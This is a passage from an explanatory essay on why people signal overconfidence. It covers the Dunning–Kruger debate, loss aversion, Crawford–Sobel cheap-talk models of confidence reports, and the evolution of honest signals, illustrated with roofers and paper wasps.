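In the invented example, overstatement rises with ability. This prediction separates the signalling account from most others and contradicts one of the best-known findings in psychology. In 1999, David Dunning and Justin Kruger reported that students who did worst on tests of humour, grammar and logic overrated themselves most. In some of the studies, students in the bottom quarter placed themselves on average at around the 60th percentile when they were at around the 10th, according to Nautilus' *Why We Think We Know More Than We Do*. Dunning and Kruger argued that people who lack a skill are also unable to see that they lack it.

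Dawson and de Meza reply that test scores depend partly on luck. Many low scorers were unlucky with the questions. They could not have predicted this, so they look overconfident even if they judged their ability correctly. One remedy is to group people by what they expected to score instead of what they scored.

That remedy has the opposite flaw. Suppose people of every ability judge themselves correctly on average before a test, but luck and individual misjudgement each vary as much as ability does, and all three are normally distributed. People who score 10 points below the mean will on average have expected to score only 5 below it, which looks like overconfidence among the unskilled. People who expect to score 10 points above the mean will on average score only 5 above it, which looks like overconfidence among the skilled. Both patterns appear in the same data even though ability and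 overconfidence are unrelated.

Dawson and de Meza say that their analysis treats randomness in scores and in predictions equally. They applied it to data from several thousand people in one of the largest modern replications of the Dunning–Kruger experiments. People with higher expectations performed better and were also more overconfident. The University of Bath's *New research turns the Dunning-Kruger effect on its head* says this reverses the original claim and that the most able people are the most overconfident.

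The positive link between expectation and performance is weak evidence for signalling, because it should appear whenever people know something about their own ability. The finding that overconfidence rises with ability is more specific to signalling, but it depends on how well the analysis separates ability from luck and misjudgement, which nobody observes directly. Dunning still defends the original Dunning–Kruger effect. The data are also predictions of test scores, so even a secure result would not show whether people were more overconfident because it impressed others.

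Nicholas Light and colleagues asked US adults about issues on which scientists broadly agree, such as vaccination and genetically modified food. ScienceBlog's *When 1,173 US adults in a 2022 study could bet on beating* reports that those who most opposed the scientific consensus tended to claim a more thorough understanding but score lower on a general science test. When participants could bet on scoring above average, the strongest opponents tended to earn less. Their overconfidence cost them money, as the signalling account predicts for people who know little, but that cost had not kept their confidence modest. The pattern did not hold for climate change, and the team found some evidence that it was weaker on politically polarised issues.

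### Who pays for the mistakes

The condition that mistakes harm the able less compares people with the same self-belief, not people who overrate themselves by the same amount. If a novice driver and a near-expert both rate themselves ten out of ten and therefore drive at the same speed, the novice, who has overrated himself by far more, will crash more often. Where harm depends mainly on the gap between believed and true ability, the condition holds almost automatically.

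The argument is less secure where able people have more at stake. Hospitals give their best surgeons the most dangerous operations, so a good surgeon who overestimates her skill may kill a patient, where a mediocre surgeon who did the same would only prolong a routine procedure. Even then, the death harms the surgeon only if someone holds her responsible. Similarly, when a chief executive overrates his judgement and buys the wrong company, the shareholders may bear most of the loss. When mistakes mainly harm other people, high self-belief carries little risk for either the able or the incompetent, so receivers can learn little from it.

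Dawson and de Meza's other condition, that the able gain more from a good reputation, could still keep the signal informative. It holds where clients soon learn from performance who deserved the opportunity. A good roofer who wins a contract to maintain fifty houses will keep it for years, while an incompetent one will lose it within a few winters. The condition fails when a homeowner has one leak in ten years, because he pays either roofer the same. The good roofer may even gain less from appearing confident, since satisfied customers can vouch for him.

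There is some evidence that optimists suffer from their own errors. De Meza and Dawson (2020) found that long-run well-being was 13.5% lower for people with the most optimistic expectations and 21.8% lower for those with the most pessimistic. These averages do not show whether optimism does less harm to more able people. To test that, researchers would have to measure ability and private confidence separately, then compare the later losses of equally confident people who differ in ability.

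### Loss aversion as a hidden brake

Dawson and de Meza also use signalling to explain loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. It differs from ordinary risk aversion, in which someone prefers a certain £150 to an even chance of £300 because the second £150 would add less to her happiness than the first. Suppose a woman can bet £100 to win £100, and her true chance of winning is 40%. She should refuse, because she would lose £20 on average. If she thinks her chance is 60%, she expects to gain £20 and accepts. But if she also counts each pound lost as two, the bet looks bad to her and she refuses.

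Her caution limits the harm from her overconfidence, and she has no reason to advertise that caution, so observers still see a confident person. However, perfect caution would remove the harm altogether. Less able people could then think as highly of themselves as they liked, and observers could no longer infer ability from self-belief. Dawson and de Meza answer that perfect caution would require a different, precisely set level of loss aversion for every situation, which is too demanding for the mind.

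The example supports them. If the woman always overestimates her chances by 20 percentage points and counts losses double, she accepts even-stakes bets when her true chance is above about 47%, close to the correct threshold of 50%. But if she stands to lose £300 or win £100, she accepts above about 66%, when the correct threshold is 75%. Counting losses double therefore offsets nearly all of her overconfidence in the first bet but leaves much of it uncorrected in the second.

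Dawson and de Meza also claim that people are better off with both biases than with neither, which is harder to explain. In the invented example with abilities θ, suppose that hidden caution halves the harm from any given overstatement. A person would benefit from being the only one with this caution. If everyone had it, a given overstatement would do less harm, so people would have to exaggerate more to stand out. A person of ability 2 would overstate by 1.68 instead of 0.95, and her total harm would rise from 0.45 to 0.71, while receivers would rate her exactly as before.

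Even without hidden caution, signalling makes most people in the example worse off. If abilities were spread evenly from 0 to 3, the average payoff with signalling would be 1.13. If nobody signalled and receivers rated everyone as average, each person would get 1.5, and only about the most able third do better than that by signalling. The population would gain only if accurate ratings created something of value, for instance by assigning the hardest operations to the best surgeons.

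Dawson and de Meza conclude that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman gave poor advice when he urged individuals to get rid of both biases. They may be right about one person acting alone. If the person of ability 1 became accurate, her payoff would fall from 0.65 to 0.37, because receivers would still discount her self-belief. The University of Bath has suggested that a policy that made everyone more accurate might do more harm than good, but this requires the further assumption that confident people's reputations help to put them in the right jobs.

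Overconfidence and loss aversion could also occur together without an audience. In *Second-Best Probability Weighting*, Herold and Netzer start from a fixed distortion in how people value gains and losses and ask which errors about probability would partly correct it. If people give losses too much weight, optimism helps to compensate, whereas in Dawson and de Meza's account loss aversion limits the harm from overconfidence. Researchers might distinguish the two accounts by comparing people's confidence about skills they want others to admire with their confidence about gambles nobody else will hear about, since only signalling gives a reason for greater overconfidence about the skills.

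Both accounts also assume that loss aversion is a general feature of human choice. Lejarraga and Hertwig (2021), in *Three Theories of Choice and Their Psychology of Losses*, write that evidence has accumulated against treating it as a fundamental regularity. If people are loss-averse only in some situations, loss aversion may not restrain them in others where overconfidence is dangerous. The signalling explanation of overconfidence could still hold without loss aversion.

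### Men and women

Dawson argues that signalling explains why men tend to be more overconfident than women. In his account, men historically chose partners largely by visible signs of fertility, while women looked for status, commitment and the ability to acquire resources. These qualities are harder to see, so men had more need to signal them.

The theory implies that people will exaggerate more where ability is hidden and a reputation for it is valuable. The claim that these conditions apply more to men than to women requires additional premises about mate choice in the past, and women also have valuable qualities that a partner cannot see, such as reliability or skill in finding food. A sex difference in overconfidence today could equally reflect how people now respond to confident men and confident women.

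If loss aversion evolved to restrain overconfidence, one might expect the more overconfident sex to have more of it. But the Greek news site Madata, in *Η επιστήμη εξηγεί γιατί οι άνθρωποι με υπέρμετρη αυτοπεποίθηση πείθουν τους γύρω*, reports that Dawson's earlier studies found men more optimistic and women more averse to disappointment, a related form of caution. According to Naked Science's *Эффект Даннинга — Крюгера оказался частью эволюционной адаптации*, the level of loss aversion has several causes and so need not follow confidence directly. That is a reasonable defence, but it means that comparing the sexes can hardly count as evidence that loss aversion evolved to restrain overconfidence.

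If men do exaggerate more than women, receivers need to discount the confidence of each sex differently. Suppose that reputation matters twice as much to men in the invented example, so that they overstate their ability by up to two units instead of one. A woman of ability 2 would still have a self-belief of 2.95, but a receiver who applied the discount appropriate to men would estimate her ability at only 1.4.

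## Confidence reports as cheap talk: the Crawford–Sobel model

The Dawson–de Meza model concerns sincere self-belief, but the roofer can say "I'm 90% sure" regardless of what he believes, so his statement is cheap talk. How much the homeowner can learn from it depends on how closely his interests match hers.

### When both want the right answer

Thomas and McFadyen (1995) used game theory to analyse the confidence heuristic, the habit of judging how reliable a claim is by how confidently the speaker makes it. In *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018) illustrate it with two friends, Ava and Ben, choosing a restaurant. Both would enjoy the same one more, but they would rather eat together at the worse one than miss the meal. Ava has heard about the two restaurants from her sister and Ben knows nothing about them, so he does well to follow any confident recommendation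 she makes.

Thomas and McFadyen's analysis assumes that people express confidence in proportion to how sure they are, and that listeners find more confident claims more persuasive. They proved that when people have the same interests but different information, this heuristic reliably leads them to the best joint choice. It matters most when people cannot easily put their evidence into words, because otherwise they could share the evidence itself.

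The two habits support each other. Suppose Ava's evidence points to the better of two restaurants 90% of the time, and Ben's hunch does so 60% of the time. The better restaurant is worth 10 to each of them and the worse one 6. When they disagree, Ava is right 86% of the time, so following her gives each friend 9.4 on average, while following Ben gives each 6.6. If Ben got his way by claiming to be 95% sure, he would lose as much on average as Ava. He therefore has no reason to exaggerate to a friend who listens to confidence, and she has no reason to ignore the confidence of a friend who doesn't exaggerate. The Conversation's *Confused about who to believe when information clashes* overstates the proof by saying it shows that people with these habits "will end up believing the right answers". The friends follow the better evidence, which in this example is still wrong in one disagreement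 out of seven.

Pulford and colleagues tested the heuristic on 56 students, who worked in pairs to pick a suspect from nine photographs. Each student also had a composite picture of the suspect, made with police software, that their partner could not see. On 16 of the 23 trials, one partner's composite closely resembled one of the faces and the other's resembled none. The partners could discuss the faces, and each partner's earnings depended on both their choices.

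In a pilot study, people who worked alone with a good composite chose the right face 73% of the time, and their confidence averaged about 63 out of 100. With a poor composite, they were right 7% of the time and their confidence averaged 37. If their confidence ratings are read as probabilities, the second group was badly overconfident. But a pair can still find the right face as long as the partner with the better evidence is more confident.

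The main experiment confirmed the heuristic, and a second, with geometric shapes instead of faces, found a much larger effect. In a third, Pulford and colleagues expected pairs to decide better face to face than by instant messaging. The effects were similar, which suggests that partners conveyed confidence mainly in words. Partners with strong evidence also tended to suggest an answer first, and this may have been what persuaded the others. In Schwardmann and van der Weele's hiring experiment, by contrast, most of the effect of confidence did not seem to come through the number that contestants stated, but those contestants could say only one sentence.

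Pulford and colleagues limit the heuristic to people with common interests. They write that a used-car dealer who confidently promises five more years from a car is unlikely to convince anyone, because the customer knows he wants the sale. But customers may not always be so careful. Pulford, Mangiarulo and Colman (2025) report, as their title puts it, that *Confidence signalling aids deception in strategic interactions*.

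### When the sender wants more trust than he deserves

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much cheap talk can convey when the sender's and receiver's interests partly conflict. To apply their model to confidence, let *p* be the true chance that the roofer's diagnosis is right. He knows *p*, but the homeowner knows only that all values from 0 to 1 are equally likely. She hears his report and chooses a level of trust, *t*, which might determine how much of the repair she orders at once. Her loss is (*t* − *p*)², so she does best to set *t* equal to the average *p* of roofers who would make that report. The roofer's loss is (*t* − *p* − *b*)². He wants her trust to be *b* higher than *p*, but no higher, perhaps because he would have to return if a large repair failed.

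The roofer's reports cannot stay exact. If the homeowner took them at face value, he would add *b* to the truth. If she learned to subtract *b*, he would add 2*b*, and so on. Crawford and Sobel showed that in every equilibrium the sender reveals only which of several intervals contains the truth. (Kono and Kandori's (2021) *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* corrects the proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem still holds.) In effect, the roofer can report only a few grades of confidence, such as "doubtful", "fairly sure" and "sure".

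The conflict of interest determines where one grade ends and the next begins. Call the cut-points *p*<sub>0</sub> = 0, *p*<sub>1</sub>, and so on up to *p*<sub>*N*</sub> = 1. A homeowner who hears a grade sets her trust at its midpoint. A roofer exactly at a cut-point must be indifferent between the grades on either side, because otherwise roofers close to it would switch. The trust he wants, *p*<sub>*i*</sub> + *b*, must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints:

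*p*<sub>*i*</sub> + *b* = ½ × [(*p*<sub>*i*−1</sub> + *p*<sub>*i*</sub>)/2 + (*p*<sub>*i*</sub> + *p*<sub>*i*+1</sub>)/2].

Rearranging gives

*p*<sub>*i*+1</sub> − *p*<sub>*i*</sub> = (*p*<sub>*i*</sub> − *p*<sub>*i*−1</sub>) + 4*b*.

Each grade is thus wider than the one below it by 4*b*. If the lowest has width *w*, then *N* grades fill the scale when *Nw* + 2*bN*(*N* − 1) = 1. Since *w* must be positive, *N* grades are possible only if 2*bN*(*N* − 1) is less than 1. With *b* = 0.05, this quantity is 0.6 for three grades and 1.2 for four, so at most three grades are possible.

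| Grade | True chance of being right | Homeowner's trust |
|---|---|---|
| Doubtful | 0 to 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Fairly sure | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Sure | 0.47 to 1 | 0.73 |

In this example, "I'm 90% sure" belongs to the top grade, which covers anything a roofer might say when his chance is above 47%. The homeowner learns only that his chance is in that range and estimates it at 73%. A roofer who is 98% sure cannot convey this, because one who is 60% sure would use the same words. The wording is arbitrary, so "certain" or "no problem" would work equally well for the top grade.

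A larger conflict of interest means fewer grades. The table gives the most informative equilibrium for each value of *b*. The homeowner's typical error in the table is the square root of her average loss.

| Extra trust wanted (*b*) | Most grades possible | Top grade begins at | Homeowner's typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.74 | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
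| 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0 | 0.29 |

From *b* = 0.25 upward there is only one grade, and the roofer's words convey nothing.

The homeowner errs because she knows too little, not because the roofer has fooled her. Her 73% trust in roofers who say they are sure is right on average. The roofer's bias also hurts him. With *b* = 0.05, his average loss is 0.018, about seven times the 0.0025 he would lose if he could commit to telling the truth.

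Sincere overconfidence can make reports coarser, just as a conflict of interest does. Suppose a roofer wants the homeowner's trust to match his true chance of success, but overestimates that chance by 0.05. He wants her to set her trust at *p* + 0.05, as the self-interested roofer does. If he reports what he believes, she can subtract 0.05 and lose nothing. But if he knows she does this and thinks she is wrong to, he will raise his report to compensate, and the reports will become coarser as before.

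A sender may also want less trust than he deserves. Charness and colleagues had people state how confident they were of their IQ test scores before tournaments in which the higher score won. When they gained by scaring off the other player, men overstated their confidence. When they gained by luring the other player in, both men and women understated it. In the Crawford–Sobel model, a negative *b* puts the widest grade at the bottom of the scale instead of the top, so a listener learns very little from "I'm not much good".

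The model makes honest reporting look harder than it sometimes is, partly because it lets the roofer shade the truth by as little as he likes. Wolitzky (2024) points out in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course that complete honesty can survive if the truth takes only a few possible values. If the evidence can only support a chance of 0, 25%, 50% or 75%, a roofer with *b* = 0.05 will not report the next value up, because that would earn him far more trust than he wants. With these values, honesty holds until *b* exceeds 0.125.

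The sender in the model also has only one quantity to report. A sender who always wants as much trust as possible can convey nothing about a single quantity, but he may be able to compare two credibly. In an example from Chakraborty and Harbaugh that Wolitzky presents, a seller has two goods and doesn't mind which one the buyer takes. By saying which is better, he raises the chance of a sale from one half to two-thirds. Likewise, if a roofer would earn the same from either of two repairs, the homeowner can believe him about which is more likely to work, but not about how likely it is to work. Wolitzky doubts that such honesty is robust, since even a slight preference for one repair could decide what the roofer says.

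### Gullible receivers

Receivers in the Crawford–Sobel model all see through exaggeration. *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) adds receivers who believe whatever they hear. If a fraction α of receivers is gullible and the sender cares about the average response of all receivers, he reports *p* + *b*/α. Suppose that half of all homeowners are gullible, *b* is 0.05, and a roofer with a 70% chance of being right gives all of them the same figure. He says 80%. The gullible homeowners believe him, the others subtract ten points and settle on 70%, and the average is the 75% he wanted.

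The alert homeowners now learn the exact truth, which they could not do when everyone was alert. Exaggerating too much has become risky for the roofer, because the gullible would trust him more than he wants. This limits what he reports, so the alert can work out the truth from his report. In the terms of *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019), a lie need not be deceptive. The roofer tells every homeowner the same lie, "80%", but it deceives only the gullible.

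Full decoding requires a scale with no upper limit, but probabilities stop at 100%. Ottaviani and Squintani (2006), in *Naive audience and communication bias*, analysed a scale with an upper limit, for a sender who faces one receiver and doesn't know whether she is gullible. With the same numbers, the roofer still adds ten points when his chance is below 88%. Above that he says "100%", and an alert homeowner can tell only that his chance is between 88% and 100%. Their formulas give the following results for *b* = 0.05.

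| Chance that a homeowner is gullible | Exaggeration | "100%" begins at a true chance of | Alert homeowner's typical error | Gullible homeowner's typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 30% | 0.17 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| None | Three grades only | – | 0.13 | – |

Each homeowner who learns to be sceptical makes better decisions but worsens the reports everyone else receives. When gullible homeowners become rarer, roofers worry less about pushing them too far and exaggerate more, which harms the remaining gullible ones most. Ottaviani and Squintani conclude that teaching people to distrust biased advice can make that advice less informative. They prefer to reduce the adviser's bias, for instance by cutting the ties between experts and the lobbies that sponsor them.

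The solution depends on an odd assumption about the bottom of the scale. When half the homeowners are gullible, no roofer should report less than 10%, and Ottaviani and Squintani assume that an alert homeowner who hears such a report concludes that the roofer is certain to be right. For scales with a floor but no ceiling, Kartik and colleagues make the more natural assumption that such a report comes from the sender with the lowest true value. Under that assumption, the roofer with no chance of being right would exaggerate by only 0.05, and the exaggeration would rise towards 0.10 further up the scale.

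Laboratory results fit a model with gullible receivers better than one in which every receiver is alert. In experiments by Cai and Wang, which Ottaviani and Squintani cite, senders with a large bias sent the highest available message 57% of the time. High messages were less informative than low ones, as the theory predicts, but participants communicated more than they could have if all had been fully strategic. This pattern persisted as they gained experience. Dickhaut and colleagues found that a larger bias made messages less informative and lowered the payoffs of both sides.

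### Would evolution reach an informative language?

The roofer's reports may be uninformative even where they could be informative. If homeowners ignore the reports, roofers have no reason to make them match the truth, and if the reports don't match the truth, homeowners are right to ignore them. Wolitzky notes that every cheap-talk game has such an outcome, which economists call a babbling equilibrium. With *b* = 0.05, the Crawford–Sobel model has three equilibria, with one, two and three grades.

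Crawford and Sobel thought it natural to expect the most informative of these equilibria, which both sides prefer. Wolitzky describes a later argument by Chen, Kartik and Sobel that supports this choice. A roofer who wants too much trust has no motive to understate his confidence, so a homeowner can believe him if he admits that he has no chance of being right. Such a roofer wants trust of 0.05, and confessing gets him 0. Babbling gets him 0.50 and the lowest of two grades gets him 0.20, both further from what he wants, so in those equilibria he would rather confess. The lowest of three grades gets him 0.07, which is closer to what he wants than 0 is, so only the three-grade equilibrium gives him no reason to confess.

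That argument assumes that people reason about one another's motives. The philosopher Brian Skyrms has studied how signals could acquire meaning without such reasoning, through selection or imitation. For example, animals might hunt in pairs, where one member has seen the prey's tracks and is sure of the direction half the time. It can call loudly or softly, and both animals gain if its partner follows when the caller is sure and stays put when it is not. Some callers are loud when sure and soft when unsure, others do the reverse, and partners differ in which call they follow. If slightly more than half of the callers are loud when sure, partners who follow loud calls do better and spread, which in turn favours callers who are loud when sure. If callers are split exactly evenly, the calls convey nothing, but almost any departure from an even split grows until the whole population shares one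 code, which could equally be the one in which a soft call means "sure".

Partly conflicting interests need not prevent this. Ottaviani and Squintani cite a 1993 result by Blume and colleagues that babbling cannot be evolutionarily stable when interests partly coincide, the truth has a finite number of possible values, and messages have a very small cost. The prospects are worse when interests conflict strongly. Noble's *Cooperation, Conflict and the Evolution of Communication* summarises the biologists John Krebs and Richard Dawkins's argument that common interests lead to cheap signals, which they called "conspiratorial whispers", while conflict leads to an arms race between manipulative signallers and sceptical receivers, with ever more costly signals.

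Costly signals are themselves hard to evolve. In *The Dynamics of Costly Signaling*, Wagner studied Spence's model, in which able job applicants can use education to distinguish themselves completely from the rest. Wagner found that populations changing by selection or learning seldom reach that outcome, but that mixtures in which signals are only partly informative play an important role. In *Between cheap and costly signals*, Zollman, Bergstrom and Huttegger (2013) argue that partial honesty explains animal communication at least as plausibly as traditional costly signalling does, without requiring significant signal costs.

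A simplified example shows how partial honesty can hold. A third of roofers are skilled, and a job is worth 1 to any roofer. A homeowner gains 1 if she hires a skilled roofer and loses 1 if she hires an unskilled one. Saying "I'm sure" doesn't reduce a skilled roofer's payoff, but an unskilled one has to invent a plausible story, which reduces his by 0.2. If homeowners believed all confident roofers, that reduction would have to be at least 1 to deter every bluffer.

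With a cost of only 0.2, the system is in balance when half of the unskilled roofers bluff. Skilled roofers and bluffers are then equally common among those who say they are sure, so a homeowner neither gains nor loses on average by hiring one. If homeowners hire a fifth of these roofers, a bluffer's expected gain of 0.2 equals his cost. If bluffing became more common, homeowners would hire fewer confident roofers and bluffers would lose on average, while if it became less common, homeowners would hire more and bluffers would gain. In simple models of selection, the rates of bluffing and hiring can circle around their balance values without settling on them.

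In this equilibrium, hearing "I'm sure" raises the chance that a roofer is skilled from a third to a half, and a roofer who doesn't say it is certainly unskilled. But homeowners gain nothing on average compared with never hiring anyone, and skilled roofers lose four-fifths of the work they would get if everyone were honest. If the cost of bluffing fell, homeowners would hire an even smaller share of confident roofers, and at zero cost they would hire none. Confidence is informative here only because bluffing has some cost, though much less than full honesty would require.

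According to Quanta Magazine (2013), the partial honesty that Zollman and colleagues describe is evolutionarily stable, and simulated populations can reach it. Bergstrom and others found in 1997 that complete honesty can require signals so costly that both sides would be better off if signalling had never evolved, so it is hard to explain how such signals arose. In *Communication without common interest*, Rubin, Bruner and colleagues (2020) tested the idea on people in a laboratory and found that partial communication could occur even when signal costs were too low to align the interests of speaker and listener. *Cheap talk when interests conflict* shows that low-cost signals can also evolve between individuals with conflicting interests if they interact repeatedly.

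## Checking, punishment and reputation: wasps, witnesses and advisers

In the example of partial honesty, unskilled roofers lose a little by bluffing whether or not anyone finds them out. Other people can also impose a loss on bluffers once they learn that a claim was false. Honest senders lose nothing this way unless someone mistakes them for bluffers. Such mistakes are hard to avoid when the signal is confidence, because a roofer who is honestly 90% sure will be wrong on one job in ten.

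### A penalty that honest senders avoid

Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, worked out when a signal can be honest without harming the signaller. In their simplest example, an animal can signal any quality up to its true one without harm, but it dies if it signals a higher one. Every animal therefore signals its exact quality, and none is harmed.

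Milder penalties also work if they rise steeply enough with the size of the exaggeration. Suppose a roofer earns $10 for each percentage point he adds to the homeowner's trust, and loses $12 for each point of exaggeration she later discovers. He does best to tell the truth, and then the penalty costs him nothing. If she finds out only half the time, the penalty has to be above $20 a point. Lachmann and colleagues proved that penalties without such a sharp threshold at the truth can also bring the cost of honest signalling as close to zero as one likes. They showed this for Grafen's model of mate choice and for a standard model of chicks begging their parents for food.

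Biologists therefore learn little about why a signal is honest by measuring the resources honest animals put into it. They have to give an animal a fake signal and see what happens to that animal. *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (Számadó, Zachar and colleagues, 2023) develops the same idea, and *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* reports support for it from experiments with human participants.

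Receivers can impose the penalty only if they can check the signal. Lachmann and colleagues compare the peacock's tail with the black bib of a male sparrow, which signals how well he fights. A peahen cannot verify a male's genetic quality when she chooses him, because it shows only later, in the survival of their offspring. A sparrow that doubts a rival's bib can test it by coming closer or starting a fight. The tail therefore has to be a burden in itself, while the bib can be almost no burden at all. A sparrow also cannot evolve a way to make the penalty milder, because its rivals impose it.

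By the same reasoning, free signals should fail among people in one-time dealings, on matters nobody can verify, and wherever the gain from deceiving exceeds the expected punishment. A homeowner with one leak in ten years is close to the first case, because the roofer has little to fear from her unless she tells other people.

### Wasps with painted faces

In the northern United States, many nest-founding queens of the paper wasp *Polistes dominulus* have black spots on their yellow faces, and queens with more and wavier spots tend to be better fighters. Producing the spots has no clear disadvantage for the wasp. *Visual signals of status and rival assessment in Polistes dominulus paper wasps* (Tibbetts and Lindsay, 2008) reports an experiment in which wasps chose between two patches of food, each guarded by a dead wasp with an altered face. They preferred the patch whose guard had the face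 of a weaker fighter. A weak wasp with a strong fighter's face should therefore be able to keep food without a fight, which raises the question of why weak wasps do not all have one.

In 2004, Elizabeth Tibbetts and James Dale tested whether wasps penalise others for false facial markings. According to Milius's *Paper wasps object to dishonest face spots*, they used model-aeroplane paint to make some wasps' spots more broken and others' less so. Ordinary wasps had unusually long fights with wasps whose patterns had been changed. Paint that preserved a wasp's natural pattern had no such effect, so the paint itself did not cause the longer fights.

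The experiment did not show how a wasp recognises that a face is false. In *Social Punishment of Dishonest Signalers Caused by Mismatch between Signal and Behavior*, Tibbetts and Izzo (2010) altered faces and behaviour separately. They painted some queens to look like the strongest quarter of the population, and treated some with a drug that mimics a natural hormone and makes wasps behave more dominantly. Each wasp then spent two hours with an untreated stranger of nearly the same weight. They ran 81 trials, about 20 for each combination of face and drug treatment. An observer who did not know the treatments counted bites, grapples and attempts to climb on top of the other wasp.

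| Face | Behaviour | Aggression from the stranger | Dominance between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Low | Usually settled and stable |
| Made stronger | Unchanged | Higher than in every other group | More often reversed after one had submitted |
| Unchanged | Made more dominant | Low | More often still unsettled at the end |
| Made stronger | Made more dominant | Low | Usually settled and stable |

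A strong face brought more attacks only when the wasp's behaviour did not match it. Wasps that received both treatments avoided the extra attacks, but they were hardly bluffing any more, since wasps on the same drug had dominated their rivals 70% of the time in earlier trials. Unfamiliar wasps seem to compare a rival's appearance with its behaviour.

A wasp that meets a rival that looks strong but behaves weakly can gain rank by continuing to fight. The bluffer suffers as a by-product, so this kind of punishment requires no concern for the common good. Tibbetts and Izzo propose this explanation but note that what goes on in a wasp's mind is difficult to measure. They also point out that wasps act on a rival's face, true or false, in short encounters over food of little value, but test it when the contest is longer or the prize larger. A false face could therefore still benefit its bearer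 in small disputes, much as the bluffers in Li and colleagues' simulation escaped sanctions when nobody challenged them.

The wasp evidence is weaker outside the United States. Green, Leadbeater and colleagues (2013), in *Clypeal patterning in the paper wasp Polistes dominulus*, followed a wild population in southern Spain through a nesting season. Nest founders' facial patterns did not predict the number of daughters they produced (252 wasps), their rank (97) or their survival (118). Rank was estimated roughly, from the time a wasp spent away from the nest, but the other two measures were more direct. *Testing the signal value of clypeal black patterning in an Italian population* found no sign in laboratory tests that females used the pattern to judge rivals when competing for food or defending a nest.

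A real regional difference could explain the conflict. *Geographic Variation in the Status Signals of Polistes dominulus Paper Wasps* (Tibbetts, Skaldina and colleagues, 2011) notes that many queens in Spain and Italy have plain yellow faces, so rivals there have much less information to judge them by. If the regions do differ, punishment may keep the badge honest in Michigan, where Tibbetts and Izzo caught their wasps, without explaining why the species has the badge.

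Understatement can also bring attacks. The 2004 experiment provoked longer fights when it altered spots in either direction. *Real‐time social selection maintains honesty of a dynamic visual signal* studied a cooperative fish that signals with a dark facial stripe, and found that fish with artificially darkened stripes received 2.6 times as much aggression as controls, and those with paled stripes 1.5 times as much. People seem to be more lenient toward understatement. Lachmann and colleagues imagine a used-car dealer selling a car that does 20 miles to the gallon. A buyer who was promised 30 will be angry and may sue the dealer or ruin his reputation, but a buyer who was promised 10 will hardly complain, although that claim is just as false.

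### Repeated dealings

A wasp can test a rival within minutes and punish it immediately. A homeowner has to wait for rain to test a roofer's work, and her main penalty is to take her business elsewhere and tell her neighbours to do the same. Whether that is enough to deter overclaiming depends on how much future business the roofer could lose.

Suppose that a bluff gains him *g* today, that someone exposes it with probability *d*, and that exposure costs him *v* in every later round. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight of each round relative to the one before, perhaps because the dealings may end at any time. The losses after exposure add up to

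*v*(δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = δ*v*/(1 − δ).

Honesty therefore pays when

*g* ≤ *d*δ*v*/(1 − δ).

With the illustrative values *g* = 1, *v* = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, exposure loses the bluffer 4.5 in total, so *d* must be above about 0.22. For the roofer, the bluff might earn an extra $200, and exposure might cost him $100 on each later job. If there is a 10% chance after every job that it was his last, he can expect nine more, so exposure costs him $900 on average, and about a 22% chance of that loss cancels the $200 gain. The same condition applies if he plans to bluff on every job until someone catches him, because he faces the same gain and risk on each job until then.

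| Later jobs expected | δ | Chance of exposure needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | No chance is high enough |
| 2 | 0.67 | 100% |
| 4 | 0.80 | 50% |
| 9 | 0.90 | 22% |
| 19 | 0.95 | 11% |
| 99 | 0.99 | 2% |

A roofer who is about to retire, or who drives from town to town after storms, is in the top rows. An established local firm is near the bottom, but only if disappointed clients talk to future ones. If each homeowner keeps her experience to herself, a firm with ninety-nine jobs ahead of it risks only the one or two that she might have given it. Lachmann and colleagues suggest that language helps to keep what people say honest in this way, since they can use it to tell one another who is unreliable.

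### One wrong call at "90%"

The condition treats exposure as a clear event. A roofer who says he has replaced the flashing has lied if the homeowner finds the old flashing still there. But if he says he is 90% sure that the flashing is causing the leak, he may have stated his confidence truthfully even if the cause turns out to be something else.

A failure is still some evidence against a roofer. Suppose that four in five of the roofers who say "90%" are right 90% of the time, and the fifth is right only 70% of the time. The less accurate roofer is three times as likely to fail on a given job. After one failure, the chance that the homeowner hired a less accurate roofer rises from 20% to 43%, so she probably hired an accurate one. If she dropped every roofer at his first failure, an honest roofer who is right 90% of the time would have about an even chance of being dropped within seven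 jobs.

She would need a long record to tell the two apart reliably. Suppose she accepts a 5% chance of condemning an accurate roofer and wants a 90% chance of catching the inaccurate one. By the standard approximation, she would need to check about 30 claims. With 33 claims, she could condemn any roofer with seven or more failures, which would wrongly condemn about 4% of accurate roofers and catch about 91% of those who are right only 70% of the time. Smaller exaggerations take far more claims to detect. She would need about 100 to distinguish a roofer who is right 80% of the time from one who is right 90% of the time. These figures are also illustrative, and they assume that the outcomes of different jobs are independent.

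She could avoid the calculation by punishing every failure, whether or not the roofer was honest. With the same $200 gain and $900 loss, a roofer profits from saying "90%" only if his chance of failing is below 22%, so she could infer from the claim that he is right at least 78% of the time. His claim would work like the refund offer from the first section, which is worthwhile only for someone who seldom has to pay. But an honest roofer who is right 90% of the time would now lose an average of $90 for each such claim. A roofer who is right only 80% of the time would also still profit from saying "90%".

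Lachmann and colleagues describe the same problem among sparrows. If birds sometimes misread a badge, honest birds suffer attacks meant for cheats, so signalling harms them even when every badge is true. Animals can reduce that harm by evolving clearer badges, but stating confidence more clearly doesn't remove the roofer's bad luck.

The homeowner may also have little reason to carry out the punishment. If only roofers who are right at least 78% of the time say "90%", a failure does not mean she will do better with another roofer. She may end up with a worse one if she drops a good roofer after one mistake, whereas a wasp that keeps attacking a bluffer may gain rank.

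### Witnesses who turn out to be wrong

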